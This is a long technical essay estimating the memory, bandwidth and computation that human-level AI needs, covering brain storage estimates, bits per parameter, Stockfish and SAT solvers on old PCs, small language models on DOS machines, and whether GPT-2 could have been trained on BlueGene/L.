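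The input limit hardly matters for an AI that doesn't need vision. Turing cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to show that education needs only some form of two-way communication. Someone who reads 250 words a minute takes in about 25 characters a second, and a 286 can run 500,000 cycles for each character.

If the program may also run slowly, there is no minimum speed. At one million instructions a second, it would take about three years to do what the brain does in one second, by Moravec's estimate. Such a program would be useless for most purposes, but Yudkowsky's claim would be wrong only about "human speed".

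The memory limit still applies after both changes. If human-level thought needed more than 134 million bits of incompressible knowledge, the limit would rule out a 286 whose program had to fit in the chip's own memory, but not one that could also use a disk. Home computers of 1995 typically had only 8 to 16 MB of working memory, but their disks held several hundred megabytes, well above Turing's 125 MB. Storage limits therefore make a poor argument against Yudkowsky's weaker claim, although nobody has given a good reason to believe it.

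### How much the brain stores

The memory limit would be far more useful if we knew how much a person knows. The common way to estimate this is to count synapses. AI Impacts (2015) gives 10 to 100 TB, citing a journalist's account of what neuroscientists generally believe. The upper figure assumes 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and one byte per connection. AI Impacts' own estimate of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses would give 180 to 320 TB, but it kept the lower range because that was the common view. It priced 10 to 100 TB of disk storage at $300 to $3,000 in 2015, so by this measure, storing as much as a brain does was already cheap.

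One byte per synapse is fairly close to what biologists have measured. According to the Salk Institute's *Memory capacity of brain is 10 times more than previously thought*, synapses come in about 26 distinguishable sizes, enough to store 4.7 bits each. The Independent reported a later estimate of 4.1 to 4.6 bits from a study of the rat hippocampus, a region important for memory. At 4.7 bits each, 100 trillion synapses could hold about 59 TB. But these studies measured how many states a synapse can have, so they don't show how much a person has learned.

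Byrnes tried to estimate the learned information directly, starting from GPT-3:

- He guessed that GPT-3 could be compressed to about 100 GB with little loss.
- He guessed that it held 100 times as much language and general knowledge as a person, which leaves about 1 GB for the person.
- He assumed that this kind of knowledge takes up about 10% of the cortex, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 GB.

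As a check, he noted that a person who permanently stored 100 bits a second would accumulate 10 GB in 25 years, which seemed to him, if anything, too high. His figure works out to 0.001 bits per synapse. He thinks so much redundancy is plausible because synapses also do calculations. If the brain uses one fact in a thousand different calculations, it may need a thousand synapses for that fact.

The weakest step is the factor of 100 between GPT-3 and a person, for which he had no measurement. In June 2024 he raised his limit from 10 GB to 100 GB after a reader mentioned Kim Peek, a man said to have memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. At one megabyte each, the books would take up 9 GB, or perhaps 3 GB after compression. That would fit within 10 GB but leave much less room for everything else Peek knew.

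Experiments on memory suggest a much lower figure. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer used measurements of how fast people take in and forget information to estimate that they retain around 10⁹ bits, the same amount Turing had chosen for his game.

| Estimate | Basis | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, for the imitation game | His judgement | 125 MB |
| Landauer | Rates of learning and forgetting | about 125 MB |
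| Byrnes, 2023 | Comparison with GPT-3 | at most about 10 GB |
| Byrnes, 2024 | The same, allowing for exceptional memories | at most about 100 GB |
| AI Impacts | One byte per synapse | 10–100 TB |
| AI Impacts, using its own synapse count | One byte per synapse | 180–320 TB |

The highest figure is about 2.6 million times the lowest. If memory per dollar doubles every 23 months, an increase that large takes 41 years. In 1950, Turing quoted a narrower range of 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits (1.25 GB to 125 TB).

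The low figures are estimates of how much a person has learned, and the high ones are estimates of how much the brain could store. An AI might need more space than its knowledge takes up. Byrnes suggests that a learner has to keep track of a huge number of possible explanations, most of them false, in case one turns out to be right. A system that has finished learning could discard most of them, so the extra space matters more for learning than for running the system afterwards.

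Cannell objects that running an AI would need the extra space as well. He accepts that a person's knowledge might compress to much less than 100 TB, but argues that using compact storage takes more computation. In his example, a neural network can store a three-dimensional scene very compactly, but it has to use all its parameters to work out a single point. A large index takes up more space but finds the point after checking only a few entries. If the same is true of thought, a system with the smallest possible memory would be slow, and a fast one would need much more memory. Byrnes doubts that the brain gains much speed this way, since by his estimate GPT-3 does more thinking per operation than the brain does. The trade-off is real, but nobody has measured how large it is for human-level thought.

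### From facts to bytes

Researchers can measure storage much more precisely in language models than in brains, because they can train a model on random facts and know exactly how many bits those facts contain. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and found that they could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. This took about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and with 100 exposures the models stored about half as much. Reducing each parameter from 16 bits to 8 after training did not change how much knowledge the models stored, but reducing it to 4 did.

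Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn. They found that the models could memorise at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised this limit only slightly. The limit differs from Allen-Zhu and Li's figure partly because Allen-Zhu and Li measured facts that a model can recall in answer to a question, while Morris and colleagues measured how well a model had memorised whole strings.

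Suppose a system has to know 10 million unrelated facts, each a choice among 1,000 equally likely possibilities. Each fact contains about 10 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 1,000), so together they contain about 10⁸ bits, or 12.5 MB. No program can store them in less, and they would just fit in the memory of a 286. A language model that stores 2 bits per parameter needs 50 million parameters, or 50 MB at one byte each and 100 MB at two. That is four to eight times the provable minimum.

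This overhead weakens Byrnes's conclusion that a gaming PC has plenty of memory. If a person's knowledge comes to 10 GB, a language model needs 40 billion parameters to store it at 2 bits each. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 40 GB, but an RTX 4090 has only 24 GB. If each parameter holds 3.6 bits, the model takes up 22 GB and barely fits. His later figure of 100 GB would not fit on one card at either rate. The same measurements suggest that GPT-3's 175 billion parameters can hold 44 GB at 2 bits each or 79 GB at 3.6, less than the 100 GB he assumed. Using either figure would lower his estimate for the brain in proportion.

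### When bandwidth is the limit

A program that fits in memory can still be slow if it has to read too much of that memory for each step. The time for one step is at least the larger of two quantities:

- bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth
- operations performed ÷ processor speed

An ordinary language model reads all its parameters to produce each word fragment and performs about two operations with each parameter. At two bytes per parameter, that is one operation per byte fetched. An RTX 4090 can perform 80 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A model that fills the card's 24 GB therefore needs at least 24 milliseconds per word fragment to read its parameters, but only 0.3 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. It can't produce more than about 42 fragments a second, however fast the processor is.

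If the same card runs many conversations at once, it can fetch each parameter once and use it for all of them. At around 80 conversations, arithmetic replaces bandwidth as the limit. Bandwidth therefore limits one fast copy of a system more than it limits many copies running together.

On older computers, arithmetic was often a tighter limit than reading memory. A 286 could read its full 16 MB in a little over a second, but would take about 27 seconds to do one multiplication and one addition for each byte.

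Byrnes thinks an RTX 4090 has enough bandwidth for human-level AI because it could read 10 GB of knowledge 100 times a second. It could read 100 GB only 10 times a second, even if all of it fitted on the card. He also doubts that a thinking system has to read everything it knows. People often fail to remember something until they get a hint, which suggests that most of what they know is unused at any given moment.

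Some language models already use only part of what they store at each step. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has about 21 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion of them for each word fragment, so it reads about a sixth as much data as it would if it used them all. It still has to keep all 21 billion in memory. The minimum bandwidth therefore depends on how much knowledge a system uses at each step, which could be a small part of what it stores.

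The amount of data a program must read at each step matters most when its knowledge is stored on disk. A mid-1990s disk could read a few megabytes a second, so a program that had to read 500 MB would take minutes per step. One that needed only a few kilobytes could read them in a fraction of a second, provided it could locate them without searching the disk.

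## Running modern programs on old computers

If a modern program works on an old computer, the computer was already powerful enough when it was new, and only the software was missing. Like any working example, the result is still an upper bound on C, but it also shows that a hardware overhang existed at the time and gives a minimum for its size. People have tried such tests with chess, logic problems and language models.

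### Kasparov's level on a 486

In 2020 the researcher Michael Hippke estimated how old a computer could be and still play chess at Garry Kasparov's level. He used Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016 that searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions with hand-written rules. He measured strength in Elo, the rating system of competitive chess, and put Kasparov's level at 2850. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64%, and one rated 400 points above about 91%.

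He worked in four steps:

1. He limited how many positions Stockfish could examine in a game, which imitates a slower computer.
2. He simulated 10,000 matches between Stockfish, slower versions of itself and a series of older programs, and calculated a rating for each speed.
3. He converted each speed to MIPS using published benchmarks of chess programs on old machines, assuming the same thinking time per game.
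4. He looked up when PC processors first reached that many MIPS.

| Speed in MIPS | Stockfish 8's rating |
|---|---|
| 139,800 | 3407 |
| 8,740 | 3290 |
| 1,090 | 3181 |
| 273 | 3051 |
| 137 | 2955 |
| 68 | 2831 |
| 34 | 2671 |
| 17 | 2470 |
| 4.3 | 1910 |

Stockfish plays at Kasparov's level on a computer that runs at about 68 MIPS (interpolating in the table gives 76). A 100 MHz 486, which went on sale in 1994, runs at about 70. So with the right program, an ordinary desktop computer could have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue beat him.

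Deep Blue had 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips, and its designers relied mainly on speed. According to *Chess*, a post on the programming blog Coding Horror, Deep Blue and its predecessors went from examining 50,000 positions a second in 1985 to 200 million in 1997. Relying on speed seemed sensible at the time, since Ken Thompson, who built the chess computer Belle, had estimated in the early 1980s that each doubling of speed added about 100 rating points. Stockfish examines only about 1,000 positions a second on a 33 MHz 386 and 6,200 on a 75 MHz Pentium. A 486 falls between the two, so Deep Blue examined tens of thousands of times as many positions as Stockfish could on one. Stockfish compensates by dropping unpromising moves early and looking further ahead along the rest.

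McCarthy had expected that a better understanding of chess would reduce the computing power needed in this way. The result also removes what little support chess gave to Moravec's estimate of the brain's power. If 70 MIPS is enough to play at Kasparov's level, Moravec's reasoning implies that Kasparov used his brain for chess with an efficiency of less than one in a million, instead of one in 30.

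Hippke estimated that the overhang, measured against the PC programs of each period, was slightly more than ten years at its largest, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. The gap was smaller for the slowest machines. At 4.3 MIPS, even Stockfish plays only like a good club player because it can examine so few positions.

### Errors in the chess estimate

Hippke slowed Stockfish down on a modern computer instead of running it on a 486, and he gave it 1 GB of memory throughout. A typical 486 PC had 4 to 8 MB. Stockfish uses memory mainly to store positions it has already examined, and Hippke's follow-up, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), puts the effect of the store's size at only a few points. A slow computer also needs a smaller store because it examines fewer positions. At a few thousand positions a second and three minutes a move, a 486 would examine up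 to a million positions per move. Storing them at about ten bytes each would take up to 10 MB, more than most owners had but well within what a 486 could use.

The conversion from MIPS to real machines is less reliable. Hippke estimated its error at perhaps 20%, and certainly less than 50%, but the benchmarks disagree by more than that. One gives 6,200 positions a second for a 75 MHz Pentium, while another gives 5,626 for a 150 MHz Pentium, which should be about twice as fast. A modern AMD processor examines 47 positions a second for each MIPS, compared with 20 for the 150 MHz Pentium, so estimates based on MIPS overstate the speed of old machines. If the 486 was half as fast as Hippke assumed, Stockfish's rating on it drops to about 2680. Reaching Kasparov's level would then have required a Pentium, which makes the date a year or two later, but no plausible error of this kind would make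 a supercomputer necessary.

There is also an error in the opposite direction, because ratings exaggerate differences when a program plays mostly against other versions of itself. In the Stockfish team's own tests, version 13 was 631 points ahead of version 3, but the difference is only 379 on a rating list that covers many different programs. Hippke's slowed-down versions played many of their games against Stockfish, so they may have been stronger than his table suggests.

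The results also depend on the program. In Hippke's table, doubling the speed adds about 309 points at the slow end, 124 near Kasparov's level and 32 at the fast end. When he repeated the experiment in 2021, the curve had the same general shape but different values. He compared it with a similar test of Houdini 3, a program from around 2013, which gained 303 points going from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move and still gained 79 going from 2 to 4 million. Stockfish's gain per doubling had already fallen below 70 points at around a million. A calculation based on Houdini would therefore give a different overhang in years.

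Neural networks do worse than conventional chess programs on old machines. Leela Chess Zero, which scores positions with a neural network, reaches a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, while Stockfish 8 needs about half the computing power for the same rating. A network performs many multiplications for every position, and a 1990s PC had no graphics processor to do them quickly. Some larger networks may not run on such machines at all. Chess is therefore a doubtful guide to the AI systems of 2026, nearly all of which are neural networks.

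### An old program on new hardware

Paul Christiano asked Hippke to try the reverse experiment by running an old program on a new computer. Hippke chose Rebel 6, whose series was among the strongest chess programs between 1980 and 2005. It lost all 1,000 games against Stockfish 14. This shows that modern hardware doesn't make up for Rebel's old methods, but it doesn't measure the remaining gap. The published ratings of Rebel 6 on a 1990s Pentium and of Stockfish 13 differ by 1,129 points, a gap at which one would expect only one draw in about 2,200 games.

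He then compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish, which are close enough in strength for the gap to be measured. The older version needed 32 times as much computing power to match the newer one (30 to 35 times, allowing for error). Over the same period, a good home processor had become about eight times as fast. Running the old version eight times faster closed 30 to 50% of the rating gap, depending on the rating list, so Hippke credited better methods with the other 50 to 70%. Measured in doublings, software contributed five and hardware three, which is a similar split. He tested only games of 30 seconds or less, and the newer Stockfish uses a small neural network, so the result may not hold for slower games or older machines.

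### Logic problems on a 1999 PC

Some tasks can't have an overhang. The obvious way to add two binary numbers already uses close to the fewest possible logical operations, so a better program could never have made an old computer much faster at addition. Chess may be unusual in how much it gained from better programs, so a second example is useful.

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared old and new programs on real machines from 1999 and 2019. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and looks for a combination of true and false values that makes it true. Engineers use SAT solvers to check circuit designs, among other things. The old computer was a 467 MHz Pentium III, and the new one had 2.6 GHz Xeon processors. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 problems. The table shows the average share of problems that three old and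 three new solvers solved.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 26% | 40% |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 47% | 96% |

Better software therefore helped the old computer slightly more than better hardware helped the old software. If we count every problem that at least one solver in a group managed, both groups solved 124.

New software alone adds 21 percentage points and new hardware alone adds 14, but together they add 69, nearly twice the sum of the separate gains. The newer methods benefit more from fast machines, and their developers had fast machines to test them on. The clearest example is MapleSat19, which solved 195 problems on the 2019 computer, more than any other solver, but only 77 on the 1999 computer, fewer than the other two new solvers. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation but suspected that its designers had tuned it to modern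 hardware. Hippke's method of limiting the search on a modern PC can't detect when a program is poorly suited to old hardware.

An old method can also gain almost nothing from new hardware. Grasp, a solver from 1996, solved 73 problems on the 1999 computer and 76 on the 2019 one. The computer scientist Donald Knuth's plain versions of several generations of SAT solver allow a cleaner comparison of methods. The older method backs up and tries again whenever it reaches a contradiction. The newer method also works out which choices caused the contradiction and records a rule against repeating them. Knuth's version of the older method solved 4 problems on the 2019 computer, while his version of the newer one solved 31 on the 1999 computer. But when a separate program simplified the formulas first, the older method solved 45 on the 2019 computer, so newer hardware could matter more than a newer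 method.

These percentages depend on the choice of problems. Glucose, one of the new solvers, finished nearly all of a standard set from the early 1990s in under a second each on a modern machine, while many recent competition problems are too large for the old computer. Fichte and colleagues picked a set between these extremes. They also used an unusually well-equipped PC, with 1.5 GB of memory, because modern operating systems and solvers need at least 1 GB. The experiment shows what a Pentium III processor could do with plenty of memory, but a typical 1999 PC might have done worse.

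### Language models under DOS and Windows 98

In 2023 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released llama2.c, a short program that runs language models of the same design as Meta's Llama 2. The programmer Yeo Kheng Meng adapted it in 2025 for DOS, the operating system of early PCs, and tested it on eight computers. EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* describes a similar test on a Pentium II with 128 MB of memory, bought on eBay for £118.88. Both tests used small models that Karpathy had trained on children's stories.

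The table gives speeds in tokens a second. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

| Computer | Memory | 260,000 parameters | 15 million | 42 million | 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 486, 66 MHz, 1990s | 32 MB | 2.08 | did not run | did not run | did not run |
| Pentium MMX, 200 MHz, 1996 | 96 MB | 15.32 | 0.43 | did not run | did not run |
| Pentium II (EXO Labs) | 128 MB | 39.31 | 1.03 | not reported | not reported |
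| Pentium III, 667 MHz, 2001 | 512 MB | 80.04 | 2.35 | 0.89 | did not run |
| Pentium M laptop, 1.7 GHz, 2004 | 2 GB | 331.6 | 11.55 | 4.42 | 1.71 |
| Core i5 laptop, 1.7 GHz, 2020 | 16 GB | 386.36 | 10.51 | 3.89 | 1.53 |

On the two oldest machines, memory limited which models would run. In Karpathy's *tinyllamas* collection, the smallest model is only 1.06 MB, but the 15-million-parameter file is 60.8 MB, nearly twice the memory of the 486. The 42-million-parameter file, at 167 MB, is too big for the Pentium MMX. Some other failures had a different cause, probably a bug, since a 2024 desktop with 128 GB of memory also failed to load the two largest models.

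A better program could have done more with the same machines. The model files use four bytes for each parameter. At one byte each, the 15-million-parameter model would take about 15 MB and fit on the 486. Judging by the speeds in the table, it would produce a token every 20 to 30 seconds. On the smallest model, the 486 performed about 1.1 million useful operations a second, roughly a third of the speed given earlier for a 486 PC. Yeo called the work a "simple weekend job". His program gains so little from newer hardware that a 2020 laptop runs the three larger models slightly more slowly than a 2004 laptop.

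EXO Labs also estimates a speed of 0.0093 tokens a second for a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, or about 108 seconds a token. At that rate, a 100-word answer would take about four hours. EXO Labs based the estimate on running a piece of the model that fitted in memory and on measurements of the disk's read speed. The estimate looks optimistic for a machine with its original disk. At the speed the Pentium II reached with the 15-million-parameter model, the arithmetic alone would take about 65 seconds a token. That leaves 43 seconds to read at least 1 GB from disk, even at one byte per parameter. Most disks of 1998 could not read that fast. The estimate is more plausible if the computer can read and calculate at the same time.

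### What models of this size can do

A speed of 2 tokens a second is useful only if the model writes coherent text. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) tried to find the smallest language model that can write coherent English. They suspected that small models usually fail because their training text covers too many subjects. So they trained small models on short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote using only words a typical three- or four-year-old knows. GPT-4 then graded each model's completions of about 50 new story openings.

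| Model | Parameters | Grammar (out of 10) | Consistency (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 1 million | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| TinyStories | 2.5 million | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| TinyStories | 8.3 million | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| TinyStories | 33 million | 8.4 | 9.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 125 million | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4 | not published | 8.8 | 9.9 |

The 1-million-parameter model wrote sentences but often lost track of the story, and it answered none of the questions about everyday facts correctly. The 2.5-million-parameter model could complete a sentence about a tired girl coming home by sending her to bed, but it failed a simple reasoning problem. In the prompt, a girl who likes cats and dogs asks her mother for a dog, and her mother refuses. The model had the girl ask her mother for a dog again, while the 33-million-parameter model had her ask her father for a cat.

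The comparison with GPT-2 favours the small models, because they were trained only on children's stories and GPT-2 on many kinds of web pages. GPT-4 also graded work that imitated its own writing. Even so, the results show that grammar and a consistent plot need far less hardware than the language models of 2019 suggested, if the subject is narrow enough.

The model that ran on Yeo's 486 is about a quarter of the size of the smallest model in the table. It is intended for "unit tests and such", meaning routine checks that software works, rather than for writing well. The 486 could have run the better 2.5-million-parameter model, which needs only 2.5 MB at one byte per parameter and would produce a token about every five seconds. That model would also fit in the 8 MB of memory on the Cray-1, a supercomputer from 1976, which could produce about three tokens a second at a tenth of its peak speed.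 If these estimates are right, the hardware to run a program that writes simple stories existed in the 1970s, though nobody seems to have tested this on a Cray.

Conversation takes a larger model. In 2026 the programmer Simon Willison tried a 340-million-parameter model trained on texts from the British Library. He guessed that it would need at least four times as much training data to start to feel like a useful conversational partner. He finds that Alibaba's current Qwen models start to get interesting at 2 billion parameters. At half a byte each, 2 billion parameters take up 1 GB, which fits in the 2004 laptop. At the speed Yeo measured on that laptop, it would produce a token about every 11 seconds. The Cray-2 of 1985 also had 2 GB of memory, and its peak speed of about 1.9 × 10⁹ FLOP/s was five times what the laptop achieved. If someone had given a laboratory the parameters, it could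 therefore probably have used a Cray-2 to hold a very slow conversation with a language model in 1985.

Hobbyists have since put language models on much weaker machines. AIToolly (2026) describes Soul Player C64, a model with about 25,000 parameters that runs on an unmodified Commodore 64 and takes about 60 seconds per token. *Autoregressive Language Model on the 6502 Processor*, an online discussion from 2026, concerns a model that must fit in 25 KB along with its program. *Z80-μLM, a 'Conversational AI' That Fits in 40KB*, by quesomaster9000, presents a model that runs on the Z80, another 8-bit processor, and can learn a simplified game of Twenty Questions. These programs show that the design of a modern language model fits on a home computer of the early 1980s, but not that its abilities do, since the Commodore model has only a fortieth of the parameters of the model that failed every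 factual question.

### Work that newer computers did

None of these programs were developed on the old computers that run them. Stockfish's developers test new versions by playing them against old ones, which takes many thousands of games because a typical improvement is worth only a few rating points. A fast desktop processor from 2021 examines about 71 million positions a second with Stockfish 8. A 75 MHz Pentium would need nearly 32 years to examine as many positions as this processor does in a day. Programmers in 1994 could have tested their ideas in shorter games or on many PCs at once, and a good idea doesn't always need extensive testing, so it is unclear how much of Stockfish's advantage they could have achieved.

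Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Karpathy's smallest model took about ten minutes to train on an A100, a data-centre chip from 2020. Its training settings imply about 10¹⁶ operations, which would have taken Yeo's 486 roughly 300 years.

The TinyStories models also depended on much larger models to write their training data, but people could have written it if they had known in advance that the stories were worth writing. The collection holds about two million stories. If a person can write one in ten minutes, the whole set would take about 200 working years, much less than the 3,000 that Turing's sixty programmers would have spent in fifty years.

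Very small networks can be trained on old machines. *Training a Neural Network in 16-bit Fixed Point* describes training one on an emulated BBC Micro, a home computer from 1982. In *ATTN/11* (2026), the programmer dbrll trained a transformer on a real PDP-11/34A, a 1970s minicomputer. The model has 1,216 parameters and learns to reverse a row of eight digits. The whole program uses 19.2 KB of memory.

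The first version, written in Fortran, would have taken about 6.5 hours to train. Giving each part of the network its own learning rate (how far its parameters move at each training step) reduced this to an estimated 2.5 hours. Rewriting the program in assembly language, with whole-number arithmetic instead of floating-point, reduced it to 5.5 minutes. These software changes made training about 70 times faster on the same kind of computer. But dbrll first worked out the arithmetic on a modern computer, using software that records every intermediate value, and had some help from AI tools.

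The PDP-11 experiment shows that researchers in the 1970s had enough hardware to train a tiny transformer. It's much less clear that they would have seen any reason to pursue the idea. An ordinary program can reverse eight digits in a few lines, without any training, and the advantages of transformers become obvious only in models far too large for a PDP-11.

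## When today's models could first have been trained

GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI with 1.5 billion parameters, would have fit in the 2 GB of memory on a 1985 Cray-2 at one byte per parameter, and could have produced a token every few seconds. Training it on that machine would have taken more than 16,000 years. No computer could have trained GPT-2 within a few months until 2005, twenty years after the Cray-2 could have run it.

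### Why training takes so much more

To produce a token, a language model multiplies each parameter it uses by a number and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter. Training repeats this calculation for every token of the training text, then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations again. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) derived the rule of thumb that most estimates now use:

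training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

running FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters, for each token

The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, puts attention at less than 10% of the total compute for models of that period. The rule is also close to a detailed count for a newer model. *Apertus* (2025) estimates that training a Swiss model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴.

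Dividing one formula by the other shows that training a model of any size takes as much computation as using it to generate three times as many tokens as it was trained on. The table applies this to GPT-3 and to the largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 175 billion | 49 billion |
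| Training tokens | 300 billion | 33 trillion |
| FLOP to train | 3.2 × 10²³ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| FLOP to produce one token | 3.5 × 10¹¹ | 9.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Years of running one copy, at ten tokens a second, that would use as much computation as training | 2,900 | 310,000 |

The newer model takes less computation to run than GPT-3 but about 31 times as much to train. The extra training is partly the developer's choice. DeepMind's Chinchilla model of 2022 popularised the rule that a fixed amount of training computation produces the best model at about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) calculates that developers who expect heavy use should train a smaller model on more text than this, because the savings in running it outweigh the extra training. Developers can therefore use much more training computation than the minimum needed for the same ability.

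Raising a person takes proportionally far less computation, about 20 times as much as a year of adult work by Byrnes's estimate. The ratio is low because a brain does roughly the same amount of processing whether it is learning or working, and an upbringing lasts about twenty years. At ten tokens a second, reading GPT-3's training text once would take 950 years.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes says he has no great explanation for the difference. He reports, without endorsing it, the suggestion that people stop learning far too early for the size of their brains. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses counts as a parameter, then by the Chinchilla rule a person would need 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, which would take about six million years at ten tokens a second. Byrnes replies that the brain stores much less than its number of synapses suggests, that people's skills level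 off with practice, and that the cortex probably learns too differently from a transformer for the rule to apply. The storage point isn't enough on its own, because even a model with 40 billion parameters, enough for his original estimate of 10 GB, would need about 2,500 years of reading at the same rate.

Another possible explanation is that evolution did much of the training, so counting only one lifetime understates it. Byrnes thinks evolution's contribution is small enough for a few programmers to work out by trial and error. If he is right, and somebody finds a method that learns as efficiently as a person, 80 machines that can each run a human-level system at human speed could train one in three months. Cannell expects training to take about 1,000 graphics cards, because of memory rather than speed. The calculations below all concern transformers, which need far more training than such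 a method would.

### GPT-2 on BlueGene/L

The blogger Dynomight asked whether BlueGene/L, the world's fastest computer from 2004 to 2008, could have trained GPT-2. The amount of computation is uncertain, and Dynomight's four estimates range from 1.9 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The lowest assumes that the model went through its training text only once, when in fact it made several passes. One of the highest comes from a DeepMind model of about the same size, trained on 14 times as much text, which *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists at 2.52 × 10²¹. Dynomight settled on 10²¹ and divided:

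10²¹ FLOP ÷ (2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) ≈ 3.6 million seconds ≈ 41 days

Dynomight dates GPT-2 to 2018, but OpenAI released it in 2019. The speed is the machine's benchmark result, and TOP500 (2005) lists its theoretical peak as 3.67 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The fastest scientific program, the materials simulator Qbox, ran somewhat slower than the benchmark. NNSA (2006), the US nuclear weapons agency that owned the machine, announced Qbox's record of 2.07 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. A particle physics program reached about 20% of peak.

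| Speed assumed for BlueGene/L | FLOP/s | Days to train GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical peak | 3.67 × 10¹⁴ | 32 |
| Benchmark | 2.81 × 10¹⁴ | 41 |
| Qbox | 2.07 × 10¹⁴ | 56 |
| Particle physics program | 7.05 × 10¹³ | 164 |

Modern training runs achieve similar shares of peak speed. *MLSYSIM* (2026) lists 38 to 43% for Meta's Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s and 46.2% for Google's PaLM. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports only 21% on Nvidia's B300 chips, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. Two to five and a half months is therefore a reasonable range for BlueGene/L.

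The amount of computation is a larger source of error. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), says OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, for about $43,000. At 40% utilization, 32 chips would perform about 10²¹ operations, which agrees with Dynomight. But Karpathy's cost assumes $8 an hour per chip, and Google charged that for a board of four chips. If he meant 32 boards, the total was nearer 4 × 10²¹ operations, and BlueGene/L would have needed over seven months even at Qbox's speed.

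Dynomight did not check whether GPT-2 would fit in Blue Gene/L's memory. *The Blue Gene/L Supercomputer* (Moreira and Salapura, 2007) describes a machine with 65,536 nodes (small computers with two processors each), which had 512 MB of memory apiece and 32 TB in all. Training a model takes more memory than running it, because the usual method stores four numbers for each parameter: its value, the latest correction, and two running averages of past corrections. At four bytes per number, training GPT-2 requires 24 GB for these numbers, far more than one node has. Spreading them over 128 nodes would use 188 MB on each and leave over 300 MB for intermediate results. The whole machine could then hold 512 copies of the model, each working on a different passage.

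The network connecting the nodes would probably have been fast enough too. OpenAI updated GPT-2's parameters after every 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, and the arithmetic for one such update takes about 23 seconds at Qbox's speed. Each node then has to combine its share of the corrections with those from the other copies of the model, which takes about half a second over one of its links. The 128 nodes that share a copy must also exchange results at every layer of the model, roughly 2.5 GB per node for each update. That would take 14 seconds over a single link, but each node had six. These rough figures suggest that communication would have slowed training without making it impossible.

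The machine's owner could have afforded the training run. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *DOE announces ASCI contract* (2002) describes a $290 million contract that covered both BlueGene/L and a second supercomputer, Purple. Even if we charge the whole contract to BlueGene/L and spread it over five years, 56 days would have cost about $9 million. That is 200 times what Karpathy estimates OpenAI paid in 2019. The laboratory would also have had to interrupt its nuclear weapons research.

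### Sixteen million gaming cards

In 2012, AlexNet, an image-recognition network that helped start the boom in deep learning, trained for five or six days on two GTX 580 gaming cards. Epoch AI simulated how large a training run someone with unlimited money could have done with the same card, and found that about 16 million cards could have performed 10²⁶ operations in three months. At $300 each, the cards would have cost around $5 billion.

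The difficulty is to divide one calculation among so many cards without leaving most of them waiting for data. The simulator's best layout for the main part of the network divides the work in three ways at once:

- It makes 1,024 copies of the model. Each copy processes different text, and the copies then combine their corrections (data parallelism).
- It cuts each copy into 32 groups of layers, which pass their results along like stations on an assembly line (pipeline parallelism).
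- It splits the large tables of numbers in each layer among 512 cards, which work on the same step together (tensor parallelism).

Each copy of the model is spread across 32 × 512 = 16,384 cards, which together have 49 TB of memory, so 1,024 copies use 16.8 million cards. By the Chinchilla rule, 10²⁶ operations suit a model with about 910 billion parameters. Such a model needs 15 TB during training, so each copy has enough memory.

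Old cards have an advantage here because slow processors are easier to keep supplied with data. Epoch AI assumes that a GTX 580 exchanges 1 GB a second with cards in other machines, compared with 100 GB a second for an H100. The H100 calculates about 600 times as fast, so the GTX 580 has about six times as much network capacity relative to its computing speed.

Several of the simulator's inputs are guesses, which Epoch AI marks as speculative. They include the delay when one card sends data to another (5 microseconds, even between different machines), the delay in starting each matrix multiplication, and the share of peak speed that a single card can sustain (85%). The simulated run keeps at least 80% of that, or 68% of the advertised speed, compared with 38 to 43% for Llama 3. At 40%, the run would take about three and a half months instead of three. Even at 20%, it would take only seven,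 so these guesses affect the date less than one might expect.

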